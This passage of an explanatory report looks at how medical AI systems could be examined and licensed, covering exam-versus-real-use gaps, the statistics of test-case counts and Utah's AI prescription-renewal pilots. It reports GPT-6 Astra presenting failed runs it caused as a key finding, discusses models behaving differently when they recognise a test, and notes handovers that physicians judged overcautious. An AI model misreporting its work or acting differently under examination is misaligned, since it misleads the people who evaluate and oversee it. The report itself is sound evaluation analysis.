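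The conversations help to explain why. Of the 30 that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The models typically suggested two or more conditions, only about a third of which were right, and people were poor at choosing among them. A doctor would have asked for the missing facts, but a written exam never tests that skill because its questions already contain everything needed to answer them.

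Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. The models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients were not much better predictors. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results across scenarios were unrelated to theirs. These results suggest that regulators would struggle to test patient-facing systems without real patients.

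The participants imagined being ill, and the researchers collected the data in 2024 with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, so the 34.5% figure may be out of date. The mismatch between exam scores and users' results will probably last longer, because exam questions still don't involve a conversation.

Some users get much more help from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 medical students to work through written cases with or without a model. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it. For a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can weigh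 the model's suggestions, which may explain why they benefited more than the participants in the Oxford study, though the two studies also used different cases.

However, experts do not always benefit from using AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, while the AI alone did better than the radiologists did either way. So models can be very good at realistic clinical tasks when they receive all the information and nobody has to interpret their output. Exam scores are a better guide to how well a model performs such tasks than to how well it advises the public.

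### Current models at work

Tests on office work show a similar gap with newer models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the group gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October 2026 the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still counts as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

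*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up that included newer models, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A regulator could not have relied on those scores to show that either model was ready to work without review.

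These tasks come from one employer and none of them is clinical. Models are also improving at such work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a wider set of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a paying client's standard when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Exam scores were already high when that rise began, so they would have been a poor way to track it.

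### Weaknesses a pass mark can hide

A pass mark is based on the total number of right answers, so a candidate can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. This is tolerable for people because their abilities tend to go together. A doctor who answers difficult questions about kidney failure can be expected to recognise an ordinary overdose. Models are less predictable. McCoy called this a "fragile frontier", and some of the unevenness is visible even in broad scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model with the best overall score on Epoch's index trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming.

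Different models can also fail on the same questions. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on professional exam questions and found 15 that every model got wrong. Several required multiple steps of reasoning, and others concerned unusual subjects such as casino systems. Some were ambiguous, so the exam was partly at fault. Still, using one of these models to check another would not have caught these errors.

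The best score on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study still leaves about 67 wrong answers out of 1,273. The total does not show whether those errors concern obscure enzymes or common emergencies. Examiners could set a separate minimum for each area and require every candidate to answer certain questions correctly. They should also ask the same question several times in different words, because asking it once could miss a wrong answer that a slightly different wording would produce. In the Oxford study, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

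### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators exposed Volkswagen for selling diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A language model could also behave differently when tested, without anyone having planned it. Medical exam questions are easy to recognize because they typically describe one patient in a tidy paragraph and end by asking for the most likely diagnosis. Researchers have also found statements that a task looks like a test in the reasoning that models write before answering.

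Recognising an exam hardly matters for factual questions, because it does not supply the answer. It matters more for conduct, such as whether a system admits doubt, refuses an improper request for opioids or hands over a case it cannot manage. A system might do all of these under examination and fewer of them in a busy clinic. Agreeing too readily with the user, one of the failings Bressman wants examiners to look for, could also change in this way. It is unclear how much this affects clinical advice. Examiners could find out by making test cases resemble ordinary requests, including spelling mistakes, and comparing the answers with a sample from real use. A marked difference on similar cases would be a reason to distrust the exam result.

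### What a better examination would include

A better exam would start with an analysis of the system's job. In Bergman's rural clinic, the system would have to take a history from someone who leaves things out, notice danger signs, apply current local rules and refer cases outside its scope. Existing written exams cover little of this. They don't have to, because supervisors see how young doctors talk to patients during residency.

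The system should also sit the exam with the reference sources it will have at work. *AusClinBench* tested models on Australian policy from memory and then again with the relevant clause in front of them. Across 3,398 pairs of a model and a question, the model was wrong only from memory in 20.1% and wrong both times in 2.4%. Most of these errors would disappear if the system could reliably find the right document. Human exams are also starting to allow reference sources. The American Board of Internal Medicine lets candidates use a common reference tool, and a randomised experiment found that this did not change what the exam measured when there was a time limit. The researchers suspected that, with unlimited time, someone who was not a doctor might pass by looking everything up. A time limit barely constrains a model that reads a long document in seconds, so the questions would have to test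 whether it applies the rule correctly. On one Australian question, every wrong answer given with the clause in view was that no exception applied, although the clause allowed for "exceptional circumstances".

Examiners would need a steady supply of new questions and would have to keep them secret. Software can produce hundreds of variants from a template, but Margolis and colleagues caution that experts still have to select and edit them, and that seeing one variant may help a candidate answer the next. Examiners could also alter existing questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes three kinds of alteration that together cover 68% of its original exam questions. One removes combined options such as "answers C and D are correct", so the model has to identify every correct answer.

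A system that talks to patients should be tested with people. Bean and colleagues recommend doing this before any public release, starting with written scenarios and moving towards more realistic conditions. Such testing need not be very expensive. They paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, although that excludes the doctors' and researchers' time. The same test could help to set the pass mark. Since an Angoff panel has no clear idea of what a borderline model is like, examiners could give the same cases to practising clinicians and compare their results with the model's, paying particular attention to dangerous mistakes.

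Even a good result on such an exam would only justify letting the system try the work under supervision. Jabbour and colleagues suggest shadowing as one way to begin, in which the system produces answers for live cases and staff compare those answers with their own decisions but do not act on the system's output.

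## How many test cases a licence needs

Before a system works unsupervised, someone has to decide how many cases it should get right. Utah is letting companies try out AI systems on prescription renewals, with a doctor checking roughly the first 250 cases before anything goes to a pharmacy. However, 250 cases can only rule out fairly high failure rates.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all cases, and each test case is an independent sample of the same work. The chance of passing one case is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails often would rarely get through a long test without a mistake, so a clean result is evidence against high values of p. Statisticians usually discard any value that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

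(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a system handles 250 test cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. The 5% threshold gives the bound its "95% confidence", which describes the method. If examiners used the method on many systems, the true failure rate would exceed the bound for at most about one in twenty of them.

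The rule also gives the number of clean cases needed, which is 3 divided by the highest tolerable failure rate. Lohn lists four safety levels from IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard, for equipment that operates only on demand. They allow roughly one failure in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 uses, so demonstrating them would take 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 clean cases. Even with no errors, 250 cases are too few to demonstrate the second-lowest level.

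Most pass marks allow some errors, which raises the bound. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Five disagreements in the first 250 would leave agreement at exactly 98%, so Legion can have at most four. To find the bound, examiners calculate the disagreement rate at which the chances of zero to four disagreements add up to 5%. That rate is about 3.6%, three times the bound for 250 requests with no disagreements.

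| Disagreements in the test | Rate observed | Upper bound on the long-run rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 250 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 4 of 250 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Luck also matters a lot with only 250 cases. A system that would disagree with doctors 3% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing Legion's first stage, while one that would disagree only 1.5% of the time, and so deserves to pass, would fail about a third of the time. Retakes make bad systems more likely to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure, but if it gets 20 attempts on fresh cases, the chance that it does so at least once is 64%. An authority therefore needs to know about every attempt.

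### Disagreement and harm

Legion's pass mark counts disagreements with doctors, most of which probably hurt nobody. Doctronic, another company in the Utah scheme, renews a much wider range of prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's system recommended in the first five months. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, which does not mean they had found that the renewal would injure the patient. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* put the risk in the disagreements reported so far between none and "minor-to-moderate", and recorded no serious safety incidents.

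Doctors also disagree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed among themselves. Yesil (2026), *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports 97% agreement after a second review. If both are right, much of the 9% disagreement came from differences between reviewers, and a human doctor might also struggle to reach 98%.

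The reviewing doctors could also have agreed with a harmful renewal, because they judged each one on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the doctor would see a complete-looking record and agree. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The rate of harm could be well below the rate of disagreement or above it, so the 3.6% bound on disagreement does not apply to harm.

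An authority could instead follow up 250 patients and apply the rule to harm directly. If none came to serious harm, the rate of serious harm would probably be below 1.2%. But a service handling 100,000 renewals a year could still seriously harm up to 1,200 people. The follow-up would also have to last long enough for slow harms to appear.

### Spreading the cases over many drugs

The 1.2% bound applies to the average failure rate across the whole test. Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so 250 cases come to about 1.3 per drug. Real requests are uneven, so a common blood-pressure drug might account for dozens of cases while many other drugs had none. A system could get every renewal of one of those missing drugs wrong and still score perfectly. Even for a drug with one case, the equation gives p = 0.95 at n = 1,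 so a correct answer rules out only failure rates above 95%.

To reach the 1.2% bound for each drug separately, examiners would need 250 × 192 = 48,000 clean cases. Medical Economics (2026) reported a compromise, in which doctors review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) specifies the first 250 patients. Counting by class would help, but one class can contain quite different drugs. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner whose dose can depend on the patient's kidneys. A pharmacologist may be able to judge whether success with one drug is evidence about the other, but examiners can't work that out from the formula. Dividing the cases by age, pregnancy and other illnesses as well as by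 drug would leave almost every combination untested.

### Rare disasters

The number of test cases needed becomes impractical when the failure is rare and deadly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a case. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

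That figure assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because the deaths would be further apart. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a distance close to the lower figure, but mostly while carrying passengers, after regulators had let them onto the road. A companion commentary, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), adds that cars released before they are fully proven might improve faster and save more lives overall, unless an early crash turned the public against them.

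Aviation's targets are stricter still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

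Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system makes one decision a day and testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could cover the aviation target. Software that renews prescriptions has some of this advantage, because it could work through years of requests in days. But somebody has to judge whether each answer is right, and they point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer. In medicine, the limit would usually be doctors' time.

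### Assumptions behind the rule

The rule of three requires independent cases, but real cases often resemble each other. The same patient may come back for a refill every month, or software may generate five versions of one question. If 250 cases are really 50 cases in five near-identical versions each, the useful number is closer to 50 and the bound is about 6%.

Future use also has to resemble the test. Butler and Finelli explain that a conventional program is either right or wrong on a given input, and that its failures look random only because the inputs vary. A language model's answers may also vary by chance, but its failure rate still depends heavily on who uses it and what they ask. The first people to try an AI refill service may be younger, or more comfortable with an app, than later users. Some users will also look for weaknesses on purpose, and a failure rate measured on typical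 users does not predict what these attackers can do, because they choose inputs to make the system fail. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found possible vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which judged that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users.

Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the test because, strictly speaking, any change to the model sets n back to zero. In the proposal that forms part of its agreement with the state, Doctronic promises regular updates to safety parameters and "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The system that finishes the 250 cases may therefore differ from the one that started them. Repairing each error as it turns up also changes the system. The repaired version is probably better, but it has not passed the earlier cases, and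 the repair may have broken something else.

### Why a short examination can be enough for a person

Examiners can rely on a short driving test because they already know a great deal about people. Taken alone, the test would be almost worthless. By the rule of three, ten miles without a crash rules out only drivers who crash more often than about once every three miles, whereas Americans report roughly one crash per half a million miles. But someone who can merge, park and obey signals almost certainly also sees the road as other people do, fears injury and knows that a child may follow a ball into the street. Examiners also have the record of the millions of drivers who passed similar tests, so the test only has to show that this candidate is probably like them.

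There is no such population for a new model, and models' exam results are uneven. Examiners therefore have to test directly for many abilities they can assume in a person.

Missing a weakness also has different consequences for a model than for doctors. If 10,000 patients take two drugs that are dangerous together, and 1% of doctors don't know about the interaction, about 100 patients are at risk, and a colleague may notice the pattern. If one model treats all of the patients and has a 1% chance of the same gap, the expected number at risk is still 100, but the actual number will be close to either zero or 10,000. Chance variation in the model's answers may spare some patients, though it won't help much if the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

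New doctors could not each complete 48,000 supervised renewals, but a model needs to do so only once per version. Reviewing the cases at five minutes each would take one doctor 4,000 hours, or about two years. That is a modest expense for a service meant for millions of patients, so the figure of 250 seems to have been taken from human training.

### Making up for missing cases

Bayesian methods let examiners count evidence from before the test. Examiners assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then revise the probabilities as results arrive. If the earlier evidence counts as 1,000 cases without a failure, another 250 without a failure lower the bound on the failure rate to about 3/1,250, or 0.24%. Deciding how many cases the earlier evidence should count as is difficult. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations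 by video or phone. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Renewing a long-standing prescription is a different task, so those consultations might count as 500 cases, 50 or none.

Without good earlier evidence, Bayesian reasoning gives examiners little reassurance. If they start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n cases without a failure, the chance that the next m will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 250 such cases, the chance of another 250 is 251/501, or about even. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used similar reasoning in 1993 to argue that testing alone cannot justify claims of extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically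 as "relatively modest".

Simulation lets testers create many examples of rare events. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one real case out of 10,000, and testers simulate it 3,000 times. If the system handles every example, its failure rate in that situation is below about 0.1%, so this kind of failure should affect fewer than one case in ten million overall. Ordinary testing would need 30 million cases without a failure to show the same thing. The calculation depends on realistic examples and an accurate estimate of how often the situation occurs, and it covers only dangers that someone thought to simulate. Simulators are easier to trust for braking distances than for patients, since in the Oxford study simulated patients got much better results from chatbots than real people did. GlobalSpec lists simulators among the methods that Kalra and Paddock suggest in their report, along with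 accelerated testing, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, though Kalra and Paddock still expect some uncertainty to remain.

Regulators can also compare a system with people instead of setting an absolute target. This is fairer when experts disagree, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to count, so it works best for frequent events. Americans report 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet could show that it matches the injury rate with about 3.9 million injury-free miles, or the crash rate with about 1.6 million crash-free miles. Regulators would need to check the ratio of deaths to crashes for driverless cars before using their crash rate to estimate their death rate. Human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes, but a machine that avoids minor crashes could still make an unusual mistake at high speed.

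An assurance case can combine all of these kinds of evidence, and some claims need few test cases. Programmers can block controlled drugs with an ordinary list, and reviewers can read the code that enforces it. Testing whether the system detects a new side effect requires simulated and real patients. Aviation already relies heavily on evidence other than failure counts. Lohn notes that, according to aviation's main software standard, engineers cannot quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that they can produce a meaningful number in at least some cases, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

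Adding safeguards can reduce the number of cases needed, but only if they fail for different reasons. If an AI makes a dangerous error in one renewal out of 100 and a pharmacist misses one such error in ten, together they would let through a dangerous error in one renewal out of 1,000. That calculation is wrong if the pharmacist relies on the history the AI took, because the same omission would mislead both. Using a second AI as the checker raises a similar problem. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that even separately written programs fail independently, and testing for independence at very low failure rates would again take far too many cases.

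## Supervised practice before independence

Trainee doctors become independent one task at a time. A resident may write routine orders alone but still need a senior colleague in the room when putting a line into a large vein. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed calling such tasks "entrustable professional activities". Each is a recognisable piece of work, such as handing over patients at the end of a shift, and supervisors let a trainee do it alone once they trust the trainee to do so. Trust usually grows in five steps: the trainee watches, then does the task with a supervisor present, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervises others.

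Supervisors assess both a trainee's skill and whether the trainee knows when to ask for help. A trainee who knows when to ask can safely work alone sooner than a slightly more skilful one who doesn't. Supervisors also notice questions that a trainee forgot to ask, which would not appear in a written record.

Utah is trying something similar with software in its regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which the state waives certain rules so companies can test products under supervision. The first clinical task the state opened to software was renewing existing prescriptions. Bressman described this as "giving something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state rejects that description. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one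 product and one set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time.

### What Doctronic's system may do

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or remotely. The original list of 192 drugs covered conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

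The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out the steps of a renewal:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company. This also stops one person from using several accounts to collect the same drug.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose, and matches the name to the verified identity.
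3. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, then about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
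5. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or hands the case to a physician.

The AI must hand over a case if it exceeds preset thresholds for complexity, if it contains conflicting information, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to Doctronic's physicians if something looks wrong.

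These triggers depend on the data the system receives. In an article quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Jaiswal and colleagues warned that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain and Surescripts may not, such as a recent kidney test, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

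The office still decided against recommending that Doctronic be required to obtain full records. It pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills using only their pharmacy's records, and that busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and that it document the reason if a patient refuses both.

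That comparison is fair for an emergency refill, but Doctronic's pilot covers the long-term treatment of chronic disease, where the office conceded that missing information matters most. The office also argued that the drug list already left out medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. But some drugs on the list evidently do need it, since the office proposed in the same memo that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban should have current laboratory results on file, and that those taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

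### Three phases of review

In Phase 1, which the signed agreement applies to the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In Phase 3, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Each quarter they analyse the cases that the system handed over, and each year they review its overall performance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a Phase 2 in which the company samples only 10% of cases, but this conflicts with the agreement.

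The step from Phase 1 to Phase 2 matters most. In Phase 1 a physician can stop a bad renewal, but in Phase 2 the patient may already be taking the pills when a physician reads the record. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still checking every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason would not apply in Phase 2.

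The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no score for moving to the next. The measures are in Schedule B, which contains the company's safety plan. In Phase 1 they are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of cases in which its decision matches the physician's (the concordance rate), and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase 3 adds customer satisfaction and speed. The state has to approve the move to Phase 2, so it can hold the system back, but no published figure in the schedule would require it to.

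Using the approval rate as a benchmark could also reward companies for handing over fewer cases, because doing so can raise the rate. That would conflict with the state's approach, since the state says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing this.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each medication group before that group advances. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, already gave a figure per drug class in January, so Doctronic may have planned to count this way before the state required it.

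The new rule is closer to how hospitals train people, since success with one kind of work no longer releases a system from supervision in all the others. But a system could still advance in a broad group mostly because of its results with one popular drug.

### Legion and the newer pilots

Legion Health's system may renew only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance, and it may not issue new prescriptions or change doses. The system must immediately hand over a patient who may be suicidal, manic or pregnant, who reports severe side effects, or who asks for a person.

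Legion's pass mark rises from above 98% agreement to above 99% when physicians start reviewing renewals after they are issued instead of before. The higher mark makes sense because a later review may come too late to prevent an error. After this stage, review moves to random monthly samples.

In October 2026 the state announced more pilots, covering acne care and physical therapy after childbirth as well as prescription renewals (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne system, from Nolla Health, may diagnose mild cases and start treatment with creams and gels. Its terms are stricter in some ways than those for renewals, because starting a treatment carries more risk than continuing one. During the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription.

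| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose and treat mild acne |
| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | Hundreds of cases, with two physicians for each |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in Schedule B | Above 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
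| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Weekly |
| Long-term checks | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's agreement mark is lower than Legion's, but the rule on hard stops partly makes up for it. A hard stop is a situation, such as pregnancy, in which the system must refuse or hand over. If the system missed one pregnant patient in 300 cases, its agreement rate would fall by only a third of a percentage point, so it makes sense to count these errors separately. The state can also withdraw independence, as a supervisor can with a trainee. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

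### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI in 91% of the cases where it recommended renewal, which made up 72% of the total. The AI handed over the other 28%, and TechTarget reported that physicians thought 69% of these handovers were appropriate and 31% too cautious.

The 97% figure comes from the same data. According to Fierce Healthcare, it is the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one considered appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the figures work out as follows:

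- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first physician approved about 655 of them, the second approved another 43 or so, and neither approved the other 22.
- The AI handed over 280 cases. Physicians thought it was right to do so in about 193 and too cautious in about 87.

The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement with a physician. A second opinion on disputed cases can only raise the rate, because nobody rechecked the approved cases. If two doctors each queried 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99% of the renewals but both would approve only 83%, with no difference in the AI's performance. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% mark, although Legion's task is narrower.

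The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic summarises the findings. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

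These figures give a rate of about 26% (600 of 2,317), whereas the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the May results. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The May figures may leave out many people who asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, failed an identity check or gave up before the AI reached a decision. "Completed" also can't mean that the AI acted alone, at least in Phase 1, when a physician had to approve each renewal.

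If the 13 safety concerns all arose among those completed renewals, the rate was at least 2.2%, close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the May data. These concerns were not injuries, because the reviewers could intervene. But since a physician checked every case, the company's statement that there had been no adverse events is evidence about the AI and the physician together, and little evidence of how the AI would do alone.

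In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every order, and Perrone reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Later prescription counts make a rapid move unlikely for most drugs. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If these are the groups that now advance separately, at most two could have reached 250 prescriptions by the end of September, when the total was still below 600. Most of the list was therefore almost certainly still in Phase 1. At fewer than 70 prescriptions a month, nine groups would need nearly three years to reach 250 each, even if requests were spread evenly. The agreement lasted for one year, until October 2026, and the state has to decide on any extension.

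### Agreement with the company's own doctors

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the May figures. They were responsible for real patients, which gave them good reason to take care, but their employer benefits when they agree with its product. They may also know how the product usually behaves and come to accept it. The state's agreement weakens one ordinary reason for caution by promising not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient.

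Even an honest reviewer with no stake in the result can approve too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists chose the right score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

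Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything. But their workload was light, with fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, or about two a day. A reviewer facing hundreds a day, almost all of them harmless, would find it harder to stay alert. So even if review works well in the pilot, it may work less well for a popular service.

Agreement rates are also high whenever most cases are easy. If 95% of requested refills are appropriate, software that approves every request will agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and catch none of the inappropriate ones. So examiners need to compare the cases the AI approved with the ones it handed over. In the May results, physicians approved 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, but thought it too cautious in only 31% of the cases it handed over. If "too cautious" means that they would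 have renewed the drug, the AI was separating safer requests from riskier ones fairly well.

However, the physicians knew how the AI had sorted the cases. A request marked as a problem may look more worrying than the same request marked for approval, so the labels could explain some of the gap between 91% and 31%. The physicians also had only the facts the AI had gathered.

Doctronic may use the results to make the system approve more cases. Its co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to do this. The change would help patients whom the AI sends to a doctor unnecessarily, but the AI could also approve some cases that it had rightly referred. Physicians would need to repeat their review for the adjusted version. The state has indicated that it is in no hurry to make the system less overcautious.

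### Silent trials and outside reviewers

A silent trial is a strict form of the shadowing that Jabbour and colleagues suggest. The staff treating the patients never see the system's output, so it cannot influence them. Silent trials are a common way to test a hospital's prediction software, which can run in the background on existing records.

Prescription renewal would take more effort, because the chatbot collects information as well as making a decision. A clinic could ask willing patients to complete the chatbot's interview when they request a refill, while their usual doctor decides from the full record and any questions she asks. Researchers would look at each renewal that the doctor refused but the AI would have granted. If the doctor refused because of a kidney test in the clinic's files, the system needs access to those files. If she refused because the patient had told her, but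 not the chatbot, about dizziness, the interview needs to be improved. Phase 1 cannot easily separate these faults, because the reviewer starts with the AI's version of the case.

Doctors make mistakes too, so a third person would have to judge the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the AI. A silent trial can't show how patients or pharmacists would respond to a real AI renewal, so it would come before Phase 1 rather than replace it.

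Utah has started to bring in reviewers from outside the company. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's figures. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also describes plans under which auditing firms and academic health organisations would check decision logs from the care pilots, such as Nolla's, and test the systems' safeguards. Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the product, but if they read only the record the AI compiled, they will fail to notice the same questions it didn't ask, as the company's doctors did.

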